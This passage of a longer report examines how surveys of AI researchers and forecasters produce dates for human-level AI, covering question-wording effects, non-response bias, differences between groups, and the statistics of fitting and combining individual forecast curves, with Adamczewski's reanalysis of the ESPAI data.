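In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) found no such gap for a different milestone. In May 2024, they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system will be able to have experiences such as pleasure or pain. They also used two forms of the question, with fixed dates of 2024, 2034 and 2100. After fitting a curve to each person's answers, they found no significant difference in the median year between the forms (p = 0.882).

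The raw answers do differ, but the differences could cancel out around the middle. With fixed dates, the median researcher gave a 25% chance by 2034 and 70% by 2100. With fixed probabilities, the median years were 2030 for 10%, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%, which implies roughly 18% by 2034. Researchers asked for probabilities therefore gave a higher one for the early date and a lower one for the late date, as Tversky and Kahneman would expect. Dreksler and colleagues warn that the fixed-probabilities form had no "never" option, which may have made its dates earlier. Since the milestone, the dates and the options all differed from ESPAI's, it is hard to tell which of them made the gap disappear.

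Perhaps most respondents have no curve in mind and work out an answer when they see the question. Only 7.6% of those in the 2023 round said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would be developed. The reanalysis by AI Impacts mentions the view that expert opinion on this question is "undefined or unstable", so that some of the apparent disagreement between experts is sensitivity to wording.

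Wording also changes people's answers to questions that matter far more to them, such as how long they will live. In *Life Expectancy as a Constructed Belief* (2013), John Payne and colleagues asked some people for their chance of living to various ages and others for their chance of dying by those ages. The first group's answers implied lives about seven to nine years longer. If people can't give consistent probabilities for their own deaths, it isn't surprising that computer scientists can't give them for human-level AI, which doesn't exist yet.

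### Asking about past progress

ESPAI has a third way of estimating the date, which asks respondents about past progress instead of asking for a prediction. The economist Robin Hanson proposed it in 2012, after asking AI researchers he met how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. They typically answered 5% to 10%. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

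The method is attractive because it asks researchers about progress they have seen in their own area instead of asking them to predict the future. AI Impacts calls its version the "outside view", a term for forecasts based on the past record rather than on a picture of how events will unfold. Respondents name the area they have worked in longest and say how long they have worked in it. They then estimate what fraction of the distance to "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area" the field has covered since they started.

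If a respondent has worked in an area for t years and progress has covered a fraction f of the distance in that time, then at a constant rate

total time from start to human level = t / f,

time still to go = t / f − t.

Suppose Amara has worked on speech recognition for five years and thinks the area has come 25% of the way in that time. At that rate, the whole distance takes 5 / 0.25 = 20 years, so 15 years remain. If she had said 10%, the total would be 50 years and 45 would remain. A small change in a low percentage can therefore move the date by decades. Three respondents in 2023 answered 0%, and the organisers replaced their answers with a tiny positive number to avoid dividing by zero.

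This method produced the median projection of 19 years mentioned earlier, which is close to the direct forecast of 24 years for HLMI. Grace and colleagues give the formula as time divided by the fraction of progress, but don't say whether they then subtracted the years already worked. If they didn't, the 19 years are counted from when each person started working in their area. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years, so the time remaining would be shorter, perhaps around 14 years.

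The calculation also assumes a constant rate, although 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area and 17% said it had been faster in the first. Suppose 10 of Amara's 25 percentage points came in the first two and a half years and 15 in the next two and a half. If progress continues at the more recent rate, the remaining 75% will take another 12.5 years instead of 15. If the rate keeps rising by half every two and a half years, it will take only about six. Grace and colleagues therefore regard the 19 years as an overestimate for the areas themselves.

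Distance to human level also has no natural unit. Imagine that a speech recogniser got 40% of words wrong when Amara started work on it five years ago and now gets 10% wrong, while people get 5% wrong. If asked how much of the gap has closed, she could reasonably count percentage points and answer 30 out of 35, or 86%. She could also reasonably count halvings of the error rate and answer two out of three, or 67%. At the same pace, the recogniser would reach human level in another ten months by the first measure and two and a half years by the second.

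The biggest weakness is the step from single areas to AI as a whole. HLMI requires AI to do every task, but about half the areas would reach human level after the median one. Some tasks don't belong to any research area, so the projection omits them. Some areas, such as reinforcement learning, are methods rather than tasks, and one very successful method could automate everything while the other areas are still far from human level. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that no particular share of areas corresponds to general human-level AI. The closeness of 19 and 24 years is therefore weak support for the HLMI date, though a gap of a century would have been a reason to doubt it.

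Hanson's much longer estimate shows how strongly the answer depends on the period people look back on. He asked about twenty years that ended just as deep learning was taking off, while the median ESPAI respondent in 2023 looked back on five years that included the rise of large language models. The samples and questions also differed, but a method that relies on past progress will produce shorter timelines after a boom than after a slump.

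### What survey organisers do about it

AI Impacts found in its early rounds that answers depended on the wording. Its main remedy has been to keep all the versions and continue assigning them at random, so that it can measure the effect each time. It also tries out questions on test respondents, who say aloud what they think each question means as they answer it. This can catch misunderstandings, but the framing effect has persisted, probably because both forms are clear.

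Keeping the wording constant also helps AI Impacts compare survey rounds, even when it doesn't know which wording is best. The 2016 report by Grace and colleagues and the one on the 2023 round both chart a separate HLMI curve for each form, although their headline dates come from an average of the two. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also links to the anonymised answers, so others can separate the forms themselves. Such checks would also be useful elsewhere, such as for the LEAP scenario question whose wording *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) disputes.

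Dreksler and colleagues partly addressed the "never" problem by asking separately for the probability that AI systems will never have subjective experience. The median researcher gave 10%, and the mean was 29%. Asking this separately makes it possible to tell people who expect a late date from people who doubt it will ever happen.

Readers may not see every result even when each is published separately. In its reanalysis, AI Impacts looked at twenty articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for HLMI or full automation of labor. Six of those seven reported only the HLMI date, the earlier of the two, and one reported both.

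## Who is asked, and how far do they disagree?

AI Impacts can measure the effect of wording because it randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a question. The same method can't be used to compare AI researchers, superforecasters and the heads of AI companies, since people aren't randomly assigned to those roles. If these groups give different dates, it may be because they know different things, or because people who already expected AI to arrive soon were more likely to join one group than another.

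### Where the forecasters come from

The organisers of ESPAI find respondents through published papers. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from the previous year's papers at six leading AI venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR). They found email addresses for 20,066 people, of which 18,459 worked. They offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, sent at least four reminders and got 2,778 responses, or 15% of the working addresses. In 2022 they had written only to a random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML. Adding four venues made almost no difference to the HLMI date, as the dates from authors at the two original conferences and from the rest were only about three months apart.

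Portfolio reports that the organisers of the 2024 round sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%. They then removed almost a quarter of the respondents, who were outside the target group and had been invited by mistake, which left 1,580 for the analysis.

The Forecasting Research Institute instead surveys the same panel repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its report on LEAP, describes monthly surveys of experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists, and of the general public. The institute also questions superforecasters. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the first results on his blog, puts the public sample at about 1,400 "especially engaged" people, who probably follow AI more closely than most people do. LEAP also asks about investment, electricity use and working hours, which economists may judge better than programmers,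 though they may know little about how to train a neural network.

A much smaller group, of 59 people, answered a 2026 survey for the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who lead work on AI safety. Even if they were a random sample of safety leaders, the margin of error on a result of 50% would be about 13 percentage points either way. They also chose to spend their careers on the dangers of advanced AI, which people who think such AI is a century away are less likely to do.

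Metaculus users sign up on their own and choose the questions that interest them. According to Grace and colleagues, the site's median forecast for the first general AI system moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Some of that change could come from new users joining rather than existing users changing their minds. LEAP can separate the two by comparing each member's answers with their earlier ones.

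*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and universities including Berkeley and Princeton. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about when it might happen. Percentages from only 25 people give little information about the field as a whole, but an interviewer can ask people what they mean by a milestone and why they expect it when they do.

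### The people who don't answer

The ESPAI dates could be wrong because of non-response bias, since 85% of the researchers contacted did not respond and their views may differ from those of the researchers who did.

Suppose organisers invite 1,000 researchers to a survey. Half of them expect HLMI in 2035 and half expect it in 2065, so their average is 2050. The first half find the subject more exciting, so 20% of them answer, compared with 10% of the second half. The organisers receive 100 answers of 2035 and 50 answers of 2065, which average 2045, five years too early. The response rate is 15%, as in ESPAI. If 15% of each half had answered, the average would have been correct with the same response rate.

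The general formula for the error in the average is

error = Cov(r, d) / R.

Here d is the date a person expects, r is the chance that this person answers, and R is the overall response rate. The covariance Cov(r, d) is negative if people with earlier dates are more likely to answer, and zero if r and d are unrelated. In the example, the covariance is −0.75 and R is 0.15, so Cov(r, d) / R = −0.75 / 0.15 = −5 years.

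A given covariance therefore causes more bias when the response rate is low, but a high response rate doesn't guarantee the right answer. If 80% of the first half and 60% of the second half had replied, the response rate would have been 70%, and the date would still have been about two years too early.

The ESPAI organisers have tried to limit the covariance between people's opinions and their likelihood of responding, and to look for signs of it. Their invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that opinions about risk wouldn't affect who took part. This works less well for timelines, because the description leaves out human extinction but still lets people who are excited about AI progress see that the survey is about it.

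The survey team also checked whether people left once they saw the questions. In 2023, 3,270 people opened the survey and 492 of them left without answering anything. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. This rules out a large bias from people skipping the HLMI question because they found it silly, but the check doesn't cover the roughly 15,000 people who never opened the survey.

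Grace and colleagues compared public information on 369 people who responded to their survey and 589 who didn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

These differences affect the forecast date only if the groups also expect HLMI at different times. The organisers found no significant difference by citation count, but each of the four groups they compared had only about 55 people, so they could easily have missed a gap of several years. Respondents who did their undergraduate degree in Asia differed clearly, expecting HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

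We estimate that correcting the sample for region would make the overall HLMI date about 0.8 years earlier, a much smaller shift than a change of wording produces. Of the 1,609 people in the regional comparison, 624 (39%) had studied in Asia. If they were 84% as likely to respond as the average person, their share of everyone invited would be about 46%. Increasing their weight by those 7 percentage points would move the average date by about 0.07 × 11 = 0.8 years.

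The same kind of correction can't deal with differences of opinion unrelated to region, age or employer. If two people have the same age, laboratory and number of citations, the one who thinks HLMI is close may still be more likely to reply. AI Impacts partly addressed this problem by looking only at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who were therefore unlikely to have taken part because of strong views. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is good evidence that the risk result wasn't caused by worried people being more likely to reply. It is weaker evidence about dates, because a person can be enthusiastic about rapid progress without having thought much about its social effects.

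Readers argued about the 15% response rate in the comments under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). A commenter called "lilly" pointed out that leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60%, and thought a survey with such a low rate should hardly change anyone's view of what AI researchers believe. She suggested writing to a random 4,000 people and paying each respondent $100. Grace replied that she had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, it had lowered the response rate. Lilly doubted this and asked whether the difference was statistically significant.

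Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked the critics how large they thought the bias was. About 40% of respondents had given at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. He calculated that for the true figure to be 20%, worried researchers would have to be about three times as likely to answer as the others. He found that implausible for a survey about "progress in AI", since the largest demographic differences in response rates were only about 1.5-fold. A difference of that size would mean the true share was about 30% or 50%, depending on which group was more likely to answer.

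The same reasoning applies to dates. In the example with 1,000 researchers, if those who expected HLMI in 2035 were 1.5 times as likely to answer as the others, they would make up 60% of the sample and the average would be 2047, three years too early. Only a very strong link between opinion and response would produce an error as large as the 17-year gap between the two question forms. Lilly is right that nobody can exclude such a link at a 15% response rate, but her only evidence for one was the impressions of two professors she knew.

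AI Impacts accepts that it could do more, such as paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the extra respondents answer differently. Until someone does this successfully, the changes between rounds are safer to use than the dates themselves. If people who expect HLMI early are overrepresented to the same degree in every round, the bias largely cancels out when rounds are compared. The response rate fell from 15% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, so it is less certain that the bias cancels out in the latest change, from 2047 to 2042.

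### Researchers at the leading companies

According to Portfolio, the organisers of the 2024 round think the sample probably contains too few researchers from frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI models. These companies have published less and less at the six venues in recent years, so many of their researchers don't get an invitation and would be missing even if everyone invited replied. The 2023 comparison suggests that those who do get an invitation are also less likely to reply, since industry researchers in general were less likely to do so.

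The ESPAI dates are probably later than they would be if the survey's list included every researcher at the leading AI companies. Field and colleagues found that academics were more sceptical than frontier-laboratory researchers about explosive growth scenarios. But their 25 interviewees were not a random sample, and someone can doubt explosive growth and still expect HLMI soon, so the size of the effect is unknown. It may not be large, because most AI researchers work elsewhere and the survey counts every person equally. Even a complete set of answers from the leading companies would have a limited effect on the median.

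The main disagreement is about whether to weight all respondents equally. A survey of what the field thinks should give a doctoral student in Warsaw the same weight as a senior researcher at OpenAI. If the goal is the most accurate date, the OpenAI researcher might deserve more weight, especially on what AI will be able to do next year, because she may already have used models that the student hasn't seen.

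### The same question for different groups

Metaculus and ESPAI ask different people and use different definitions, so a gap between their dates could come from either. In a few cases, researchers have put the same question to different groups. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist, did so in 2017 for *Expert and Non-expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment* (2018). The table combines his results with some from LEAP and ESPAI.

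| Question | One group | Another group |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP: median year for AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Experts: 2050 | Superforecasters: 2047 |
| LEAP: share of US working hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 | Experts: 18% | Public: 10% |
| Walsh: year with a 50% chance of human-level AI | Experts: 2061 | Non-experts: 2039 |
| ESPAI, 2016: years until a 50% chance of HLMI | Educated in North America: 74 | Educated in Asia: 30 |

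The experts and superforecasters in LEAP give dates for AGI that are three years apart, a small gap for an event that both groups expect more than twenty years from now. Anyone using the LEAP date therefore hardly needs to decide which group to trust. Experts and superforecasters do disagree about the risk of human extinction from AI. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%.

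The public seems to expect faster progress than experts in some surveys and slower progress in others. Walsh's non-experts expected human-level AI 22 years sooner than his experts did, and the American public also gave early dates in a 2018 survey. But Portfolio reports that the public in LEAP expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. One possible reason is that the surveys asked different questions. Someone who has seen films about intelligent robots may easily imagine a machine as clever as a person by 2039 but still doubt that AI will help with many working hours by 2030. Another possible reason is that the public in LEAP answered after ChatGPT appeared, when people could judge from their own use of AI, while Walsh's non-experts answered years before.

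The regional gap is harder to explain. In 2016, respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI 44 years sooner than those educated in North America, and the difference was still significant in 2022 and 2023. The organisers classified people by where they did their first degree, so someone who did theirs in Beijing and now works in California is counted in the Asian group. All these researchers read the same papers and go to the same conferences, so it would be surprising for the country of their first degree to matter this much if they based their dates mainly on technical evidence. General attitudes to technology may influence an expert's timeline as much as knowledge of AI does.

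Individuals within a group usually differ more than the groups do. Playtech reports that in the Cybernews poll, 46.6% said AGI already existed or could arrive within two years, and another 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The remaining third or so expected it later, thought it impossible or gave no date. AI researchers don't seem to realise how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how far their views on the timing of HLMI differed from those of the typical AI researcher, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot".

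### Whose forecast should count for more?

AI researchers know what current systems can do and which problems have resisted years of work. Sarma and colleagues consider this direct knowledge the main strength of expert surveys. But forecasting HLMI also requires some idea of how hard it is to be a nurse or a plumber. Of the occupations that ESPAI respondents named as among the last to become automatable, 91 were in the category "computer and mathematical", the largest group, compared with 56 in healthcare and 49 in management. The respondents may be right that their own kind of work will be among the last to be automated, or people may notice the hard parts of a job mostly when they do it themselves.

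Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are not experts in forecasting, and that subject experts have often forecast badly in other fields. Superforecasters, by contrast, have a record of forecasting well, but mostly on questions that resolved within a year or two, such as elections and prices. Part of their skill is starting from how often similar events have happened, and it is unclear what counts as similar to the invention of HLMI. Some questions about AI have now resolved, so superforecasters' record can be compared with that of experts, but only over short periods.

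All these groups also select themselves to some extent. Joshua Blake, commenting on Grace's post, points out that being an AI researcher "selects for thinking AI is promising". A student who believes that AI will achieve little in her lifetime will probably study something else. A higher response rate can't remove this bias, because the people whose answers would offset it never wrote an AI paper. The bias is probably strongest among safety leaders and the founders of AI companies, who have staked their careers on AI becoming powerful.

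Company heads gave some of the earliest dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, as saying at Davos in 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Portfolio reports that the median LEAP expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do.

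The heads of AI companies have an obvious reason to name an early date. Investors will pay more for a company that may soon be able to sell a replacement for most office work, and talented engineers would rather join a project that is about to succeed. But company heads also have a reason to avoid early dates, since announcing the end of most jobs may attract regulators and frighten the public. Safety organisations have an interest too, because they can raise money more easily if the danger seems close, and a professor whose methods have gone out of fashion may be glad to hear that the current ones are about to fail.

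Someone with a stake in the answer can still be right and sincere. Amodei sees his company's unreleased models and its plans for the next ones, and he may have helped found an AI company because he already expected AI to advance quickly. But outsiders can't check what he has seen, and his statement at Davos gave no probability, so they can't tell whether he was 60% or 95% sure. A company head who wanted people to take such a date seriously could define the milestone precisely and publish a full probability curve over dates, as the AI Futures forecasters do, so that others could score the forecast.

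## How are hundreds of answers turned into one date?

ESPAI respondents don't draw probability curves. Each one types three numbers into text boxes, and the analysts have to turn about 1,700 sets of answers into a statement such as "a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047". For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. They took the three year-probability pairs that each respondent gave for the milestone.
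2. They fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each respondent's three pairs.
3. For each future year, they averaged the heights of all the curves.
4. They read off the year in which the average crossed 50%.

In a 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski tested how much the result depends on these choices. He first had to write new software, because the old analysis ran in notebooks whose parts had to be started by hand in an undocumented order. He found that the type of curve has little effect, while the averaging method and the decision to treat HLMI and FAOL as one question or two matter much more.

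### From three answers to a curve

The analysts first remove answers they can't use. In 2023 they dropped about 1,360 of the 17,793 answers about milestones, many because they were incomplete. In 555 cases the probabilities fell for later dates, which is impossible. In another 117, the three probabilities added up to 100% and the person had made that mistake elsewhere, so they had probably divided 100% among the three dates. If someone typed "2033" where the question asked for a number of years, the analysts changed it to 10.

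The analysts need a whole curve for each person because people answer one form of the question with years and the other with probabilities, and these can't be averaged directly. From each curve, the analysts can read off a probability for any year.

A gamma distribution covers only times after the starting date, which suits a milestone that hasn't happened yet, and it has a long right-hand tail. Two numbers determine it, the shape k and the scale θ. The probability that the milestone arrives within t years is

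F(t) = [1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ)] × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx,

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. Raising θ stretches the curve over a longer period. With k = 1, a milestone that hasn't arrived yet has the same chance of arriving in every year, and with a higher k the curve starts flat and rises later.

If a respondent gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for t₁, t₂ and t₃ years ahead, the analysts choose the k and θ that minimise the sum of squared errors,

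(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))².

Ines, for example, gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 4 years, 50% within 19 and 90% within 64. With k = 1 the formula reduces to F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/θ), and θ = 27.4 years gives 13.6%, 50% and 90.3% for the same periods. The curve is close to her answers, though its probability for the first four years is somewhat too high.

The choice of curve matters more when a respondent's answers stop well short of 50%. Suppose someone gives FAOL 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50, which were the median answers in the fixed-years group in 2023. A gamma curve with k = 2 and θ = 94 years comes within one percentage point of all three answers and reaches 50% in 2181. Two other common curves fit about equally well, but the Weibull reaches 50% in 2165 and the lognormal in 2252. This person gave no forecast beyond 2073, so her median year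 depends heavily on which curve the analysts choose. Even so, Adamczewski found that replacing the gamma with other standard curves, including the Weibull, had little effect on the combined forecast.

Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so none can represent the view that the milestone may never arrive, although one with a very long tail can approximate that view over the next few centuries.

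### Bad fits and the choice of error measure

A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it can match any two of a respondent's points but usually not the third. Adamczewski found that the median fit in the 2023 data was acceptable, but more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, but the probability on the fitted curve was 99.98%. Adamczewski calculates that this changed the odds by a factor of 777.

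He blames the use of squared errors, which count a gap of ten percentage points the same anywhere on the curve, although moving from 90% to almost 100% is a much bigger change of opinion than moving from 50% to 40%. In the worst cases, the fitting procedure matched two of the points exactly and ignored the third.

Adamczewski prefers the log loss. For a stated probability p and a fitted probability q, it is

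−[p ln(q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)].

This is smallest when q equals p, so the penalty for a bad fit is its excess over that minimum. The table compares the two measures for two errors of similar size in percentage points.

| Stated | Fitted | Squared error | Extra log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 0.010 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 99.98% | 0.010 | 0.53 |

The squared errors are nearly the same, but the log loss is about 26 times as large for the second error. When Adamczewski refitted the gamma curves with log loss, they no longer ignored one of the points.

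He then dropped the gamma and used flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly. These clearly represent individuals better, because they match the answers each person gave. His method for constructing them is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves so others can check the results. The new curves hardly changed the combined forecast, and neither did switching to log loss. Adamczewski writes that he doesn't fully understand why, though most of the original fits were acceptable. Another reason may be that the bad fits he shows always missed the 10% or 90% point, so the errors had less effect around the median year.

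### Ways of combining the curves

Suppose a third respondent, Noor, joins Ines and Karl. She gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2050, 50% by 2120 and 90% by 2300. If we spread each person's probability evenly between the stated dates, as before, we get these chances that HLMI has arrived:

| | By 2042 | By 2045 | By 2050 | By 2090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 42% | 50% | 54% | 90% |
| Karl | 10% | 50% | 90% | about 100% |
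| Noor | 7% | 8% | 10% | 33% |
| Mean | 20% | 36% | 51% | 74% |
| Median | 10% | 50% | 54% | 90% |

The mean, which Grace and colleagues use, crosses 50% in 2050, while the median crosses it in 2045. The median is lower than the mean in 2042 and higher from 2045, so its curve is steeper and makes the group look more confident. Adamczewski found the same pattern in the real data for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations in the survey.

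The best argument for the mean is that it takes minority views into account. If one of the three is right and we have no idea which, the chance of HLMI by 2042 is the mean, 20%. If Ines then became 99% sure of HLMI by 2042, the mean would rise to 39% and the median would stay at 10%. A government worried about an early arrival would want to know about that change. However, a few careless or eccentric respondents can pull up the mean in the early years, but not the median.

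The analysts could also average years instead of probabilities. The three median years, 2045, 2045 and 2120, average to 2070, which is twenty years later than the date from averaging probabilities. This method fails badly if anyone gives an enormous number. If Noor had typed "never" for her 50% year, the organisers would have recorded 100 million years, and the average would have been more than 33 million.

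Something similar happens with the real answers. In the fixed-probabilities group, the mean time to a 50% chance was 1,310 years for HLMI and about 784,000 years for FAOL, compared with medians of 20 and 70 years. Averaging probabilities avoids this, because someone who says "never" adds a probability close to zero to each year's average. Grace and colleagues could therefore choose an arbitrary number for "never" without affecting their results.

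The median gives the same curve whether one combines years or probabilities. Adamczewski thought this was probably a theorem but hadn't looked for a proof. There is a short one for an odd number of steadily rising curves. The median probability in a given year is at least 50% if and only if most of the curves have reached 50% by then. This is also the condition for the median of the years in which the curves reach 50% to be no later than that year. The same holds for any other percentage. With an even number of curves, the two results can differ slightly because the two middle values are usually averaged.

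### The geometric mean of odds

Many forecasting researchers recommend combining odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so a 10% chance has odds of 1/9. To combine n forecasts, one multiplies their odds, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability.

The difference shows up with small probabilities. Adamczewski gives an example with two pairs of forecasts:

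| Forecasts | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

If a forecaster says 0.1% instead of 1%, the ordinary mean hardly changes, but the probability calculated by combining the odds falls by about two thirds. This larger drop is an advantage if the 0.1% reflects real knowledge, and a disadvantage if the forecaster is just overconfident.

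The method fails if anyone is completely certain. A forecast of 0% has odds of zero, and multiplying by zero gives zero, so a single such forecast makes the result 0%, however many people gave higher ones. A forecast of 100% has infinite odds and makes the result 100%. If the group contains both, the result is undefined. Many ESPAI respondents typed 0% or 100%, and in nearly every year many of the fitted curves are too close to one or the other for a computer to distinguish from it. Rounding also introduces a bias, because a computer can store a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ but rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1. The forecasts of extreme optimists are therefore rounded to certainty sooner than those of equally extreme pessimists.

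One remedy is winsorising, which means setting limits and moving more extreme answers to the nearest limit. But the analyst's choice of limits is arbitrary and can change the result a lot. Suppose nine people give a 50% chance and a tenth gives 0%. Changing the 0% to 10% gives a combined probability of about 45%, the same as the ordinary mean. Changing it to 1% gives 39%, to 0.1% gives 33%, and to one in a million gives 20%.

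In the HLMI and FAOL data, Adamczewski found that the ordinary mean roughly matches the geometric mean of odds when probabilities are limited to between about 10% and 90%. He considers these limits extreme, since the survey asks half the respondents for the years to which they would assign probabilities of 10% and 90%. Using the mean therefore amounts to distrusting any strong opinion. That may be reasonable when most respondents haven't thought much about the question, though nobody has shown that these limits are the right ones.

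While updating a literature review for the research group Epoch, David Atkinson applied the geometric mean to gamma curves fitted to another set of individual AGI forecasts. He got a 50% chance of AGI by 2043 and described the results as "pretty similar" to those from the method the forecasts' publishers had used.

### The reanalysis of the 2023 answers

Adamczewski combined all the answers about HLMI and FAOL into one curve. He fitted a flexible curve to each person's answers, then took the median across the group. The table compares his result with the earlier method. The third row is a rough estimate of the effect of merging the HLMI and FAOL answers alone, based on straight lines between the published points.

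| | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI alone, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL alone, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Merged, mean (estimate) | about 2036 | about 2080 | after 2110 |
| Merged, median (Adamczewski) | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His table gives 2110 as the median year for FAOL under the earlier method, but Grace and colleagues published 2116. The reason for the difference is unclear.

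Merging explains why the 50% date is 26 years later than the familiar HLMI date of 2047. Merging alone would have moved the date to about 2080, but using the median brought it back to 2073. Adamczewski also notes that his method gives median years for HLMI and FAOL separately that are very similar to the published ones. The later date is therefore not evidence that researchers were less optimistic about HLMI than the survey had reported.

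The 20% and 80% dates depend much more on the use of the median. By 2110, the probability is 80% for HLMI and 50% for FAOL, which averages to 65%. Merging alone would therefore have moved the 80% date past 2110, but it ended up at 2103. Most of the delay in the 20% date, from 2031 to 2048, also comes from the median, because a minority who expect HLMI very soon no longer pull the curve up.

Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement and calls the mean a reasonable option. His curve alone isn't enough to show that researchers see little risk of full automation before 2048, because that conclusion depends on using the median, which he chose mostly for convenience.

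### Should HLMI and FAOL be merged?

Adamczewski's case for merging HLMI and FAOL rests partly on consistency. He regards them as two wordings of the same question, and Grace and colleagues already merge the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, even though those disagree too. He thinks anyone who refuses to merge HLMI and FAOL because the wording matters should also separate the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers.

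He also has a practical reason for merging the dates. Most readers will remember only one, and if the organisers publish two, people can choose the one that fits what they already believe. The articles he checked nearly always gave the HLMI date. A merged date prevents that choice, but he would still publish the separate results for readers who want them.

But only one of the two merges clearly combines forecasts of the same event. The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities groups read the same definition, whereas the HLMI and FAOL groups read different ones. Respondents who read "task" narrowly would have seen HLMI as a different, easier milestone. If some also took FAOL to require deployment, as Sarma and colleagues did, the merged date averages forecasts of when machines will be able to do the work with forecasts of when they will actually do it.

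The merged date also depends on how the two questions are weighted, a choice few readers would notice. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question as the FAOL question, and Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers so that each question counted equally. This is sensible if the two wordings are equally good, but nobody knows whether they are. If every respondent counted equally instead, the merged mean would cross 50% around 2068 rather than around 2080, by the same straight-line estimate as in the table.

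2073 is a fairer summary than 2047 alone, but "2047 or 2116, depending on the wording" is better than either and nearly as short. It shows that the researchers' answers are unstable, which a single date hides. AI Impacts planned to use Adamczewski's software for later rounds of the survey, but Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) still reports separate dates for HLMI and FAOL for the 2024 round.

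### The spread behind the line

Any of these combined curves can hide how widely researchers disagree. Adamczewski's curve reaches 20% in 2048, but the middle half of individual forecasts for full automation by that year ranged from 1% to 60%. The curve reaches 80% in 2103, and the middle half of forecasts for that year ranged from 25% to 100%.

Earlier ESPAI charts showed a few dozen randomly chosen individual curves and the narrow 95% confidence band for the mean. Adamczewski replaced both with a shaded area containing the middle half of the forecasts. He considered showing the middle 95%, but it would have covered almost the entire chart. He is much more confident about this change to the display than about using the median or merging the questions.

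Some of the spread comes from wording, because the shaded area combines answers to both definitions and both question forms. But people who saw the same question also disagreed widely. Among those asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 4% to 75%. Even for retail salespeople, a much more concrete case, the middle half of those asked about 2043 gave chances from 30% to 90%.

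Respondents disagree strongly about FAOL. For 2080 and 2100, their individual curves form one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so the mean falls in the middle, where there are few respondents. The median can change sharply when a few respondents change their answers. If 51% of respondents are in the lower cluster, the median is near 0%, but if 2% of respondents then move to the upper cluster, it jumps to near 100%. The same move changes the mean by only about two percentage points.

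The variance of a combined forecast separates individual uncertainty from disagreement:

total variance = average variance of the individual forecasts + variance of their means.

Suppose one forecaster's mean date for HLMI is 2040 and another's is 2060, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. The average individual variance is 100 and the variance of the two means is also 100, so the total variance is 200 and the combined standard deviation is about 14 years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports a similar split for real experts, with individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each accounting for about half of the variation across all its questions.

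For a short summary, Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the curve instead of the median year, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This shows that the group is uncertain, but a reader could still mistake it for the opinion of a typical researcher, so he adds the range of the middle half of answers when there is room. He notes that even "the median expert thinks" is a simplification, because the survey didn't ask anyone about 2048 or 2103.

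## How are dates derived from trends and models?

Forecasters can also calculate a date for human-level AI from a trend, without asking anyone to predict it. They choose a measure that has been growing, such as the length of tasks AI can complete, and fit a curve to it. Then they decide what value would amount to human-level work and calculate when the curve reaches it.

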